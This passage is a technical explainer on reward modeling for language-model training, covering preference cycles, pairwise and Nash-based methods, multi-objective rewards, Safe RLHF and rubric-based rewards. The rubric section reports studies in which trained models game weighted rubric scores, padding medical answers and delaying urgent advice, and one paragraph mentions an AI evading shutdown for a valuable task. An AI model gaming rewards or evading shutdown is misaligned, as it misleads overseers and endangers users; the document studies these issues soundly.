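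For example, give three outputs weights of 4, 2 and 1. The population prefers the first to the second and the second to the third 67% of the time, and the first to the third 80% of the time. A panel of three labelers produces a majority cycle with probability 2.5%, whereas for a panel of 101 the probability is below 0.1%. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the theorem as showing that cycles become certain as the pool of annotators grows. The theorem is about a growing number of outputs, and in this example more annotators make cycles rarer.)

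A real population might instead consist of groups with different tastes, as in the toast example, and in that case its cycles don't disappear when more people vote. Liu and colleagues also simulated populations divided at random among the six possible rankings of three outputs, and about 6% of them had a cycle. But nothing suggests that real opinions are spread as evenly as they are in these random divisions.

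### What cycles add to the loss

A more useful quantity than the existence of a cycle is how much cycles add to the reward model's loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) divides the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knows every pooled choice rate, into two parts. A reward model computes its score from an embedding of the output, so it has to give two outputs with the same embedding the same score. Let q be the pooled rate at which people choose s over s′, and let q̃ be the average of this rate over all pairs that look the same as this one in the embedding. Then

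excess loss = E[KL(q ‖ q̃)] + E[KL(q̃ ‖ σ(R(s; p) − R(s′; p)))]

The first term, the embedding loss, measures how much the model loses by failing to distinguish some outputs. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits the preference rates between outputs the model can distinguish.

Suppose the embedding can't distinguish the funny toast A from the short toast C. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so "A or C" beats B half the time. With A and C merged, every win rate is 50%, which equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement loss is therefore zero, and all 0.057 nats of excess loss are embedding loss. If a better embedding distinguishes all three toasts, the embedding loss drops to zero and the agreement loss rises to 0.057 nats, so the total stays the same.

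The paper also proves that, when scores stay within certain limits, the agreement cost has a lower bound proportional to the share of triples that form a cycle. Cycles with stronger majorities generally raise the bound more. If one triple in 100 formed a cycle like the one among the toasts, the bound would be only about 0.0005 nats.

The experiments used synthetic data with built-in cycles, joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). On every dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and the paper concludes that richer representations can hurt.

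When a more detailed embedding keeps everything in the less detailed one, a reward model can ignore the added detail, so adding it can't raise the model's lowest possible total loss. The minimum at an intermediate level of detail is therefore more likely to come from how the experiments fitted the scores than from the detail itself. A positive agreement cost also doesn't prove that there are cycles. The earlier transitive example with three rates of 60% has an agreement cost of about 0.002 nats.

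### Models that compare two outputs

A pairwise preference model can represent any pattern of choices, including cycles, which a score for each output can't represent. It can be a language model that reads the prompt and two outputs, then answers "1" or "2" to predict which one people prefer. However, its answer may depend on which output comes first, and comparing every pair among eight outputs takes 28 runs, while a reward model needs eight.

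The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids most of this cost. It processes each output once and gives it a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, s has two coordinates (x, y) and s′ has (x′, y′), and the log odds that people choose s over s′ are

x·y′ − y·x′

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign, so the order in which they appear makes no difference. If every output has y = 1, the formula becomes x − x′, which is the Bradley–Terry model with x as the reward.

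The formula also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from s to s′. An output therefore beats those that lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. If the toasts A, B and C lie at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, each with a length of 0.895, the log odds of A over B are 0.895² × sin 120° = 0.69, which gives a choice rate of two thirds. The same holds for B over C and for C over A, so the model fits the cycle exactly. With more coordinates, it can fit any set of log odds among finitely many outputs.

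To test this, Zhang and colleagues built synthetic cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated outputs separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. No person had made these circular choices. On four such datasets, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no ranking can score above 67% if all three count equally. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results were fairly close to this limit, though Zhang and colleagues liken the model's performance to random guessing.

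On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best version of the General Preference Model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both used a base model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 91.9% against 90.6%. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, because most RewardBench questions are about which of two outputs for a prompt is better, and a model that gives each output a single score could answer all such questions correctly.

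Zhang and colleagues used each kind of model to train an assistant and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The General Preference Model gave higher win rates in all 12 matched comparisons, but it also led to longer answers, by up to 65%. After a correction for length, its win rates were lower in 10 of the 12.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a weakness in the two-coordinate version. It can't represent a fourth toast that beats A, B and C while those three form a cycle. The vectors for A, B and C would all have to lie less than half a turn ahead of the fourth toast's vector, but vectors that fit into half a turn are ordered by angle and can't form a cycle. Four coordinates are enough for some cycles with a clear winner, but for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle to which no clear winner can be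 added.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the vectors, so the log odds become

R(s; p) − R(s′; p) + a cyclic term computed from the vectors

An output is then a clear winner if its reward is high enough. To see how the two parts separate, suppose that people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. The log odds are 0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. Let each output's reward be its average log odds against all three outputs, counting 0 against itself. This gives −0.33 for A, 0 for B and 0.33 for C. Subtracting the differences in reward leaves 0.73 for A over B, B over C and C over A, a perfectly even cycle.

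Huang and colleagues also used UltraFeedback to construct synthetic cycles, this time adding a fourth output that beat the rest. Their model learned these patterns faster than the General Preference Model and reached higher accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model picks the best of several outputs, their model beat the strongest competitor by 1.23 percentage points with the 2-billion-parameter base model and by 0.85 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. But removing parts of the design changed the results by similar amounts, and three of the reduced versions did better than the corresponding full model. One of them averaged 71.25%, higher than every full model in the study.

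A policy trained with a new algorithm won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained with a Bradley–Terry model and an older algorithm. The new algorithm starts with the reward alone and gradually adds the cyclic term. Its formula gives the cyclic term a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third and last, and gives the reward a weight of at least 1.5 throughout. So the best policies came from training that relied mostly on a single score.

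### Training as a game

A pairwise preference model doesn't say which output to write, because in a cycle every output loses to another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, solve this by treating training as a game between two policies. Each writes an output for the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its output. The goal is the policy whose payoff against its worst possible opponent is as high as possible:

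max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

We can solve the game for the three toasts. Suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its payoff is

- 1/2 + (c − b)/6 against an opponent that always writes A
- 1/2 + (a − c)/6 against one that always writes B
- 1/2 + (b − a)/6 against one that always writes C

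The three fractions add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative and the policy loses to some opponent. The policy avoids this only if all three are zero, which requires a = b = c = 1/3.

In an uneven cycle, each output's share is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%. With the rates of 60%, 60% and 80% from the last example, the excess is 10 points for B against C, 30 for C against A, and 10 for A against B. At equilibrium, the model therefore writes A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%.

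| | Bradley–Terry score | Share when training on the score, without a penalty | Share in the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.27 | 0% | 20% |
| B | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| C | 0.27 | 100% | 20% |

C has the highest score because so many people prefer it to A. But 60% of people prefer B to C, so a policy that always writes C loses to one that always writes B. The equilibrium policy doesn't lose to any other policy, though it only ties with the one that always writes C. This doesn't settle whether people are better off with it on average, which is part of the question of how to combine many people's preferences.

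Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to small changes in the population. When the three groups have 34%, 33% and 33% of people, the equilibrium shares are 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C. A model trained on the score without a penalty is indifferent among the three when the groups are equal, but always writes A after this small change.

A cycle doesn't always affect the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues give an example with four outputs, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them by a small majority. At equilibrium, the model always produces the fourth. They prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium consists of a single output exactly when one output beats all the others. A Bradley–Terry fit to equally many comparisons of each pair also ranks the fourth output first in this example, so the single score leads to the right choice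 even though it doesn't represent the preferences correctly.

Training a language model won't reach the equilibrium if each new policy simply writes whatever beats the last one, because the policy would keep cycling from A to C to B and back to A. In Nash-MD, a method from Munos and colleagues, the current policy writes one output and a blend of the current and initial policies writes the other. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first output. Each training step still uses one number per output, but that number depends on the opposing policy and changes as the policies change. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the policy converges to the equilibrium if training can adjust the probability of each output separately, which isn't possible in a real network.

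Koriyama and Liang (2026) object in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that this approach is pessimistic, because it guards against a hostile opponent that a deployed model never faces. They propose repeatedly replacing the current output with a new one, drawn from the reference policy but weighted toward outputs that people prefer to the current one.

They also measure how far preferences depart from a single score. Applied to log odds, their measure is the largest error left by the best-fitting scores. It is 0.69 for the toasts but only 0.14 for the transitive example with three rates of 60%. When this error is small, both their method and Nash learning stay close to the policy that ordinary reward training produces. In the algorithms they analyze, the first step approximately reproduces that policy, using each output's average advantage over the reference policy's outputs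 as its reward. Most of the correction for cycles comes in the second step. Nash learning is therefore worth the extra effort only if preferences depart far from a single score.

### How common are cycles in practice?

Most preference data can't show whether people's preferences are circular. Detecting a cycle requires comparing all three pairs among the same three outputs, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several outputs at a time, so no individual labeler could express a circular preference, although cycles could still appear in the combined rankings if many labelers ranked the same outputs.

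Missing comparisons can also hide a cycle. If labelers never compare toast A with toast C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs that 80% of people prefer A to C. In fact, 67% prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues note more generally that a learned reward depends on which outputs were compared, whereas a pairwise preference model essentially doesn't.

Tang and colleagues found that allowing for any pattern of wins, including cycles, didn't help them predict votes on Chatbot Arena. This is some indirect evidence that strong cycles between language models are rare, though cycles on individual prompts could exist but cancel out in the average.

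If each person has a consistent ranking, the majorities in a three-way cycle add up to at most 200%, so at least one is no larger than two thirds. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's training labelers corresponds to a majority of about 84% if every pair was equally controversial. Pairs surely vary, but the majority for a typical pair in such data is probably too large to be the smallest one in a cycle. Cycles are more plausible for prompts where people want different things, such as toasts or political questions, than for factual ones.

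A direct measurement would be expensive but feasible. It takes about 70 judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a two-thirds majority from an even split at the usual 5% significance level, so checking all three pairs among three outputs would take at least 210 judgments per prompt.

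## Several qualities in one number

The labeler whose choices among three medical answers formed a cycle cared about both clarity and completeness, and the quality that decided the choice changed from pair to pair. A fixed rule that combines the two qualities into one score rules out such cycles. The most common rule is a weighted sum. If q₁, …, q_k are an output's scores for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, and w₁, …, w_k are positive weights, then

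R(s; p) = w₁q₁(s; p) + … + w_k q_k(s; p)

The weights fix an exchange rate between qualities. If helpfulness has a weight of 2 and harmlessness a weight of 3, one extra point of harmlessness makes up for losing 1.5 points of helpfulness. The rate is the same whether the output is nearly harmless or dangerous.

A criterion's influence on the total reward depends on the scale of its scores as well as its weight. If a developer starts scoring helpfulness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and keeps the old weights, helpfulness counts ten times as much. The same thing can happen unnoticed when a language model supplies the scores. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check one criterion at a time and score it by the log odds of answering "Yes". They define a criterion's gain as the difference in average score between outputs that meet it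 and outputs that don't. Its influence is its weight times its gain, so with equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10. For a judge built on the language model Mistral-7B, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

However, equalizing the gains made the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores using the correct labels, the share of output groups that the judge ranked without any mistake fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A ranking counts as correct if outputs that meet more criteria come first. One reason for the drop is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. They did better by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two outputs.

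### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a user asks how to fast for a week, and the model has three possible outputs. A detailed plan without warnings scores (1, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal scores (0, 1), and a cautious outline scores (0.45, 0.45). If the reward is a weighted average, with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the three rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the outline never gets the highest reward, even though neither of the other outputs beats it on both qualities. If the outline scored (0.55, 0.55), it would get the highest reward for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

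On a graph with the two qualities as axes, the outline lies just inside the straight line between the plan and the refusal. A weighted sum can't select a point inside that line, and with many options it can miss most of the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) tested a weighted sum on an artificial problem whose front curves inward, and 100 runs with evenly spread weights produced only extreme solutions.

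If the reward is the lower of the two quality scores, R = min(q₁, q₂), the plan and the refusal get 0 and the outline gets 0.45, so this rule selects the outline. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes a related but more flexible rule, the Chebyshev rule, which picks the option whose largest weighted distance from an ideal point on either quality is smallest. With (1, 1) as the ideal point and equal weights, the largest distance is 1 for the plan and the refusal and 0.55 for the outline, so this rule also selects the outline. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that in experiments on a problem with an inward-curving front, the Chebyshev rule found solutions that weighted sums missed, though not all of them.

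Scoring each output by its worse quality also has drawbacks. It ranks (0.45, 0.45) above (0.44, 1), which few people would accept, and it assumes that 0.45 on one scale is as good as 0.45 on the other. But it still gives each output a single number, so the example is an argument against weighted sums, not reward functions in general. A reward model trained on overall choices could learn to favor the outline if labelers do.

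If only the averages matter, the outline isn't needed. A policy that writes the plan half the time and the refusal half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beat the outline's on both qualities. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the averages policies can achieve form a convex set, so every point on the set's Pareto front is optimal for some weights. But each user receives a single output, so half of them get a plan without warnings and the other half get no help.

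Scoring by the worse quality treats these cases differently. For the random policy, the worse of the two averages is 0.5, but the average of each output's worse score is 0. As *gTLO* (2022) notes, applying a nonlinear rule to averages generally gives a different result from averaging the rule's scores. If the reward is the worse quality, the training objective J favors the outline, because J averages the scores of individual outputs. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three outputs equally often, the best policy writes the outline 98% of the time. With an equally weighted sum, the best policy writes the outline 23% of the time, and only because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

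### Putting safety first

Some developers may want every safe output to rank above every harmful one, with helpfulness used only to break ties, rather than an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. Numbers can represent this ranking. One example is the score g + arctan(h)/π from the discussion of dictionary-like orders, where g is 1 for safe outputs and 0 for harmful ones, and h is helpfulness.

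The priority disappears once training averages these scores. Suppose a bland safe answer scores 1.1, an excellent safe answer 1.4 and a harmful answer 0.2. A policy that writes the excellent answer 80% of the time and the harmful one 20% of the time has an expected reward of 1.16. That is higher than the 1.1 for a policy that always writes the bland answer, even though the bland answer ranks above the harmful one.

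A larger penalty makes training accept less risk, but never none. Suppose a new policy improves on the old one by Δ whenever its output is safe, but with probability ε it writes a harmful output that is worse than the old policy's by M. Its expected gain is (1 − ε)Δ − εM, which is positive whenever

ε < Δ/(Δ + M)

With Δ = 1 and M = 1,000, the new policy is better as long as harm occurs less than about once in 1,000 outputs. With M = 1,000,000, the limit is about one in a million. Absolute priority would require a limit of zero, which is why it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Every policy would then have an expected reward of minus infinity, so expected reward could not be used to compare them.

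Benavoli and colleagues propose using several utilities in order of priority instead of a single number. For example, if an AI system weighs obeying a shutdown instruction against completing a task on a single numerical scale, a valuable enough task justifies evading the shutdown. They therefore compare options by obedience first and use the value of the task only to break ties. They suggest that a developer's system prompt could have the same priority over a user's requests.

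Strict priority is hard to accept when it is applied to the probability of harm. A policy that causes harm 1.0 times in a million would rank above one that causes harm 1.1 times in a million, even if the first refused every question. Many developers who say that safety comes first probably want something weaker, such as being as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

### Training with a limit on harm

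Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned this idea into a training method. Their labelers compared outputs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each output as safe or harmful after checking 14 categories of harm. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model C learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. The labels give the cost a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't do, so a positive cost means an output is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe.

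Ideally, no output would have a positive cost. Because that is hard to guarantee, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

maximize E[R(s; p)], subject to E[C(s; p)] + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve this problem, they use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets the price of cost. At each stage, training improves the policy on the single score

R(s; p) − λC(s; p)

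with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference. Training also raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, training divides the combined score by 1 + λ. The two weights then add up to 1, and λ = 9 puts 90% of the weight on the cost.

The multiplier is thus an exchange rate between reward and harm. The developer chooses a limit on harm, and training adjusts the rate to meet it. Because the policy still learns from a weighted sum at each stage, this method can miss compromises too. Suppose the fasting plan has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the outline has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0. Their combined scores are 2 − λ, λ and 0.9. At least one of the first two scores is always 1 or more, so no value of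 λ gives the outline the highest score, even though it meets the limit with d = 0.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy under this limit writes the harmful plan half the time and refuses the other half. Its average reward is 1 and its average cost is 0, because the refusals' negative costs offset the plans' positive ones. Setting d = 0.9 reduces the share of harmful plans to 5%, but the policy then refuses 95% of the time. Limiting the average cost therefore does not require each output to be safe.

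Dai and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, for three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Some of the improvement probably came from new training prompts that the researchers collected by attacking the model between rounds.

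They also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, none of these models balanced the two qualities as well as the one trained with an adjustable multiplier, λ. In theory, though, a fixed weight equal to the final λ gives the same optimal policy if training includes a KL penalty and reaches the optimum. The advantage must therefore come from finding a suitable weight or from changing the weight during training.

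Neither approach guarantees the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and proposes a method that is designed to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### Reward models with several parts

Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues class this as a method that requires developers to adjust the balance between the two by hand.

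OpenAI describes a later design in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). For each safety-related prompt, the reward model gives the output two scores from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A truly unsafe output gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, and an unhelpful one gets a low reward even if it is safe. Indirect help, such as a safe alternative, also counts, so a response that offers it can get a higher reward than a bare refusal.

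Multiplying the two scores would have these properties. It would also select the cautious outline, which would get 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, while the plan and the refusal would get 0. But a reward of zero is still a finite penalty, so more helpful answers elsewhere can make up for unsafe ones. A policy that writes a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 in 90% of cases, and an unsafe answer with a reward of 0 in the rest, has an expected reward of 0.81. That is slightly more than the 0.8 for a policy that always writes a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.8.

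The weights can also depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites harmful answers and much less when a student asks for help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, first predicts ratings for 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then takes a representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the ratings.

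Most of the ratings rose with an output's length, so any such weights would have favored long outputs. To prevent this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each quality's rating, chosen so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity. The network that sets the weights learns from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over the Bradley–Terry model were in difficult chat, from 65.1 to 76.8, and reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3, while its score for ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. It isn't clear how much the changing weights contributed, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings. The weights depend only on the prompt, so all outputs for a prompt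 are scored with the same weights, and the outline about fasting would still lose.

### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, many researchers have built rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with respective weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

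With these weights, meeting one important and one optional criterion makes up for missing an essential one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, plus two important and two optional ones. An answer that only says to call an ambulance gets 1.0/3.0, or 0.33, while one that meets every other criterion but never mentions an ambulance gets 0.67.

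Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than the weighted sum. On 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on ratings without a rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when a model learns to exploit the weighted sum. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on medical rubrics and tested on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to assess whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, and which were kept out of training.

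| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's answers were about four times as long, and one ran for 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911. The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

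Grouping helps because meeting an easy criterion adds nothing to the score unless the rest of its group is also met. The best version gives each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. But credit still adds up across groups, and no version came close to the original model's appropriateness. Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model judged both measures. The effect also depends on the task, since training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points for writing.

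The criteria and the judge can also be flawed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. At regular intervals during training, they examined the criteria that each judge had newly counted as met. On medical prompts, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new passes early in training and 65% by the end. For the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

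Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that leave out important ways an answer can fail. The results in the table suggest this is only part of the explanation, because combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The rest of the loss could well come from missing criteria.

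A rubric can also include a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for every other criterion and for the final answer. In the chest pain example, a veto for leaving out the ambulance would reduce the second answer's reward from 0.67 to 0.

### Combining the parts and keeping them

Training makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, so it settles every trade-off between qualities, even if nobody has specified how much each quality should count. Listing the options on the Pareto front only postpones the decision. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers. The researchers plotted deaths, regional differences and transport distances, and left others to choose a policy. But any policy they choose will rank the patients for each liver, and so determine how much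 distance counts against urgency.

Majority voting among the qualities seems to avoid exchange rates, but it can produce cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy and efficiency and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. A single number avoids cycles. If its weights can vary with the prompt, the qualities can also count differently for a mathematics question than for a request for dangerous information.

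Having to choose a number doesn't make the choice a good one. Wang notes that engineers of self-driving cars combine safety, comfort and progress in a weighted sum and set the weights by running test scenarios. Nobody claims that these weights are a defensible way to distribute risk. If the parts of the sum are available separately, other people can at least inspect the weights and object to them.

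Separate scores also make faults easier to diagnose. In an example from the ArmoRM paper, 40% of an output's score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who sees this breakdown can remove the part due to length, while a total score would show only that the output did well. Asking labelers about each quality separately may also give better data. Dai and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when making one overall choice.

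Developers with separate reward and cost models can also change the balance later without collecting new judgments, by setting a different limit on harm and training again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. Developers can still train on one number, but they need to collect and store the separate judgments, because no one can tell from a record of overall choices whether a labeler who picked the fasting plan overlooked the danger or thought the extra detail was worth it.

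## Several people in one number

Two labelers who see the same pair of outputs often choose differently, and an agreement rate like the 73% among InstructGPT's training labelers can have different causes. All labelers might have the same preferences but mistakenly pick the output they like less 16% of the time. They might instead make no mistakes, but on every pair 16% of them prefer the output that the rest like less. Or they might all agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. In the first case, there is one reward function R to estimate, and the mistakes average out as the data grow. In the second, different people have different reward functions, and collecting more data won't remove the differences.

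Developers could distinguish these two cases by showing labelers the same pairs twice. Labelers who make random mistakes would repeat their own choices 73% of the time, while labelers with firm but different preferences would always repeat them. A reward model can't distinguish them because it learns from pooled preferences, which record what share of all labelers chose one output over another but not which labelers chose it.

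### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects labelers' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or the criterion the labeler applied. In their model, person z gives output s the value u(s, z) and chooses the output with the higher value. The pooled choice rate for s over s′ is then the share of people for whom u(s, z) > u(s′, z), counting ties as half.

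They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such choices ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average share of wins against the other outputs. The theorem assumes that labelers compare every pair of outputs equally often, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give each output any score. It also assumes a small training penalty on large scores, which guarantees that best-fitting scores exist.

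The proof is short. A pair with choice rate q and score gap d pushes the gap by an amount proportional to q − σ(d). At the best fit, the pushes on each output's score must cancel, so for every output s

Σ q(s, s′) = Σ σ(R(s; p) − R(s′; p)) + c · R(s; p)

Both sums run over the other outputs s′, and q(s, s′) is the share of people who choose s over s′. The last term comes from the penalty, with c > 0. The left side is the Borda count times the number of other outputs. The right side is larger for an output with a higher score, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the outputs in the same order.

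Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation. Each output was a number s between 0 and 1, and everyone valued it at s if it was below 0.8. Half the people valued the remaining outputs at 2s and the other half at 0, so the average value was still s. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value. For example, the output 0.9 has a higher average value than the output 0.7 but a lower Borda count (0.5 compared with 0.8).

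### How the majority's favorite can lose

Suppose people ask a model for a dinner recipe, and it could write one for spicy curry (A), mild curry (B) or plain rice (C). From best to worst, 60% of people rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spicy curry | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
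| B, mild curry | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C, plain rice | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The mild curry gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer the spicy one to either alternative. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three equally often, the best policy writes the mild curry about 95% of the time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern with five people and three colors, and calls the result counterintuitive. But the mild curry can be defended, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank the spicy one last. If each person values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 0.5 and a last choice at 0, the average values are 0.7 for the mild curry, 0.6 for the spicy one and 0.2 for the third option. These averages are the same as the Borda counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)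 describes the Borda count as a rule that favors consensus candidates.

But the case depends on the even spacing. For each person, the Borda count records how many outputs rank below a given one, but not how far below. Suppose the 60% value the spicy curry at 1, the mild curry at 0.2 and plain rice at 0, and the 40% value the mild curry at 0.5, plain rice at 0.25 and the spicy curry at 0. The averages are 0.60 for the spicy curry, 0.32 for the mild one and 0.10 for rice. The spicy curry now has the highest average as well as majority support over each of the others, but the reward model still scores the mild one highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

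The result also depends on which outputs labelers compare. If we remove the plain rice, the spicy curry wins 60% of its comparisons and comes first. It also comes first if we keep the rice and add a second spicy recipe that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. The original beats this near-copy every time, so its Borda count rises to 0.73, while the mild curry's falls to 0.60. The outputs that labelers compare usually come from a language model, so if the model often writes many versions of one answer, that could change which answer it is trained to favor. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss that protects against near-copies.

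### A majority with little at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the grant.

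Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B mentions it. 80% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 80% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher than B's by log 4, or about 1.39. But B has the higher average value, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, compared with 0.80 for A. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes both equally often, the trained policy mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

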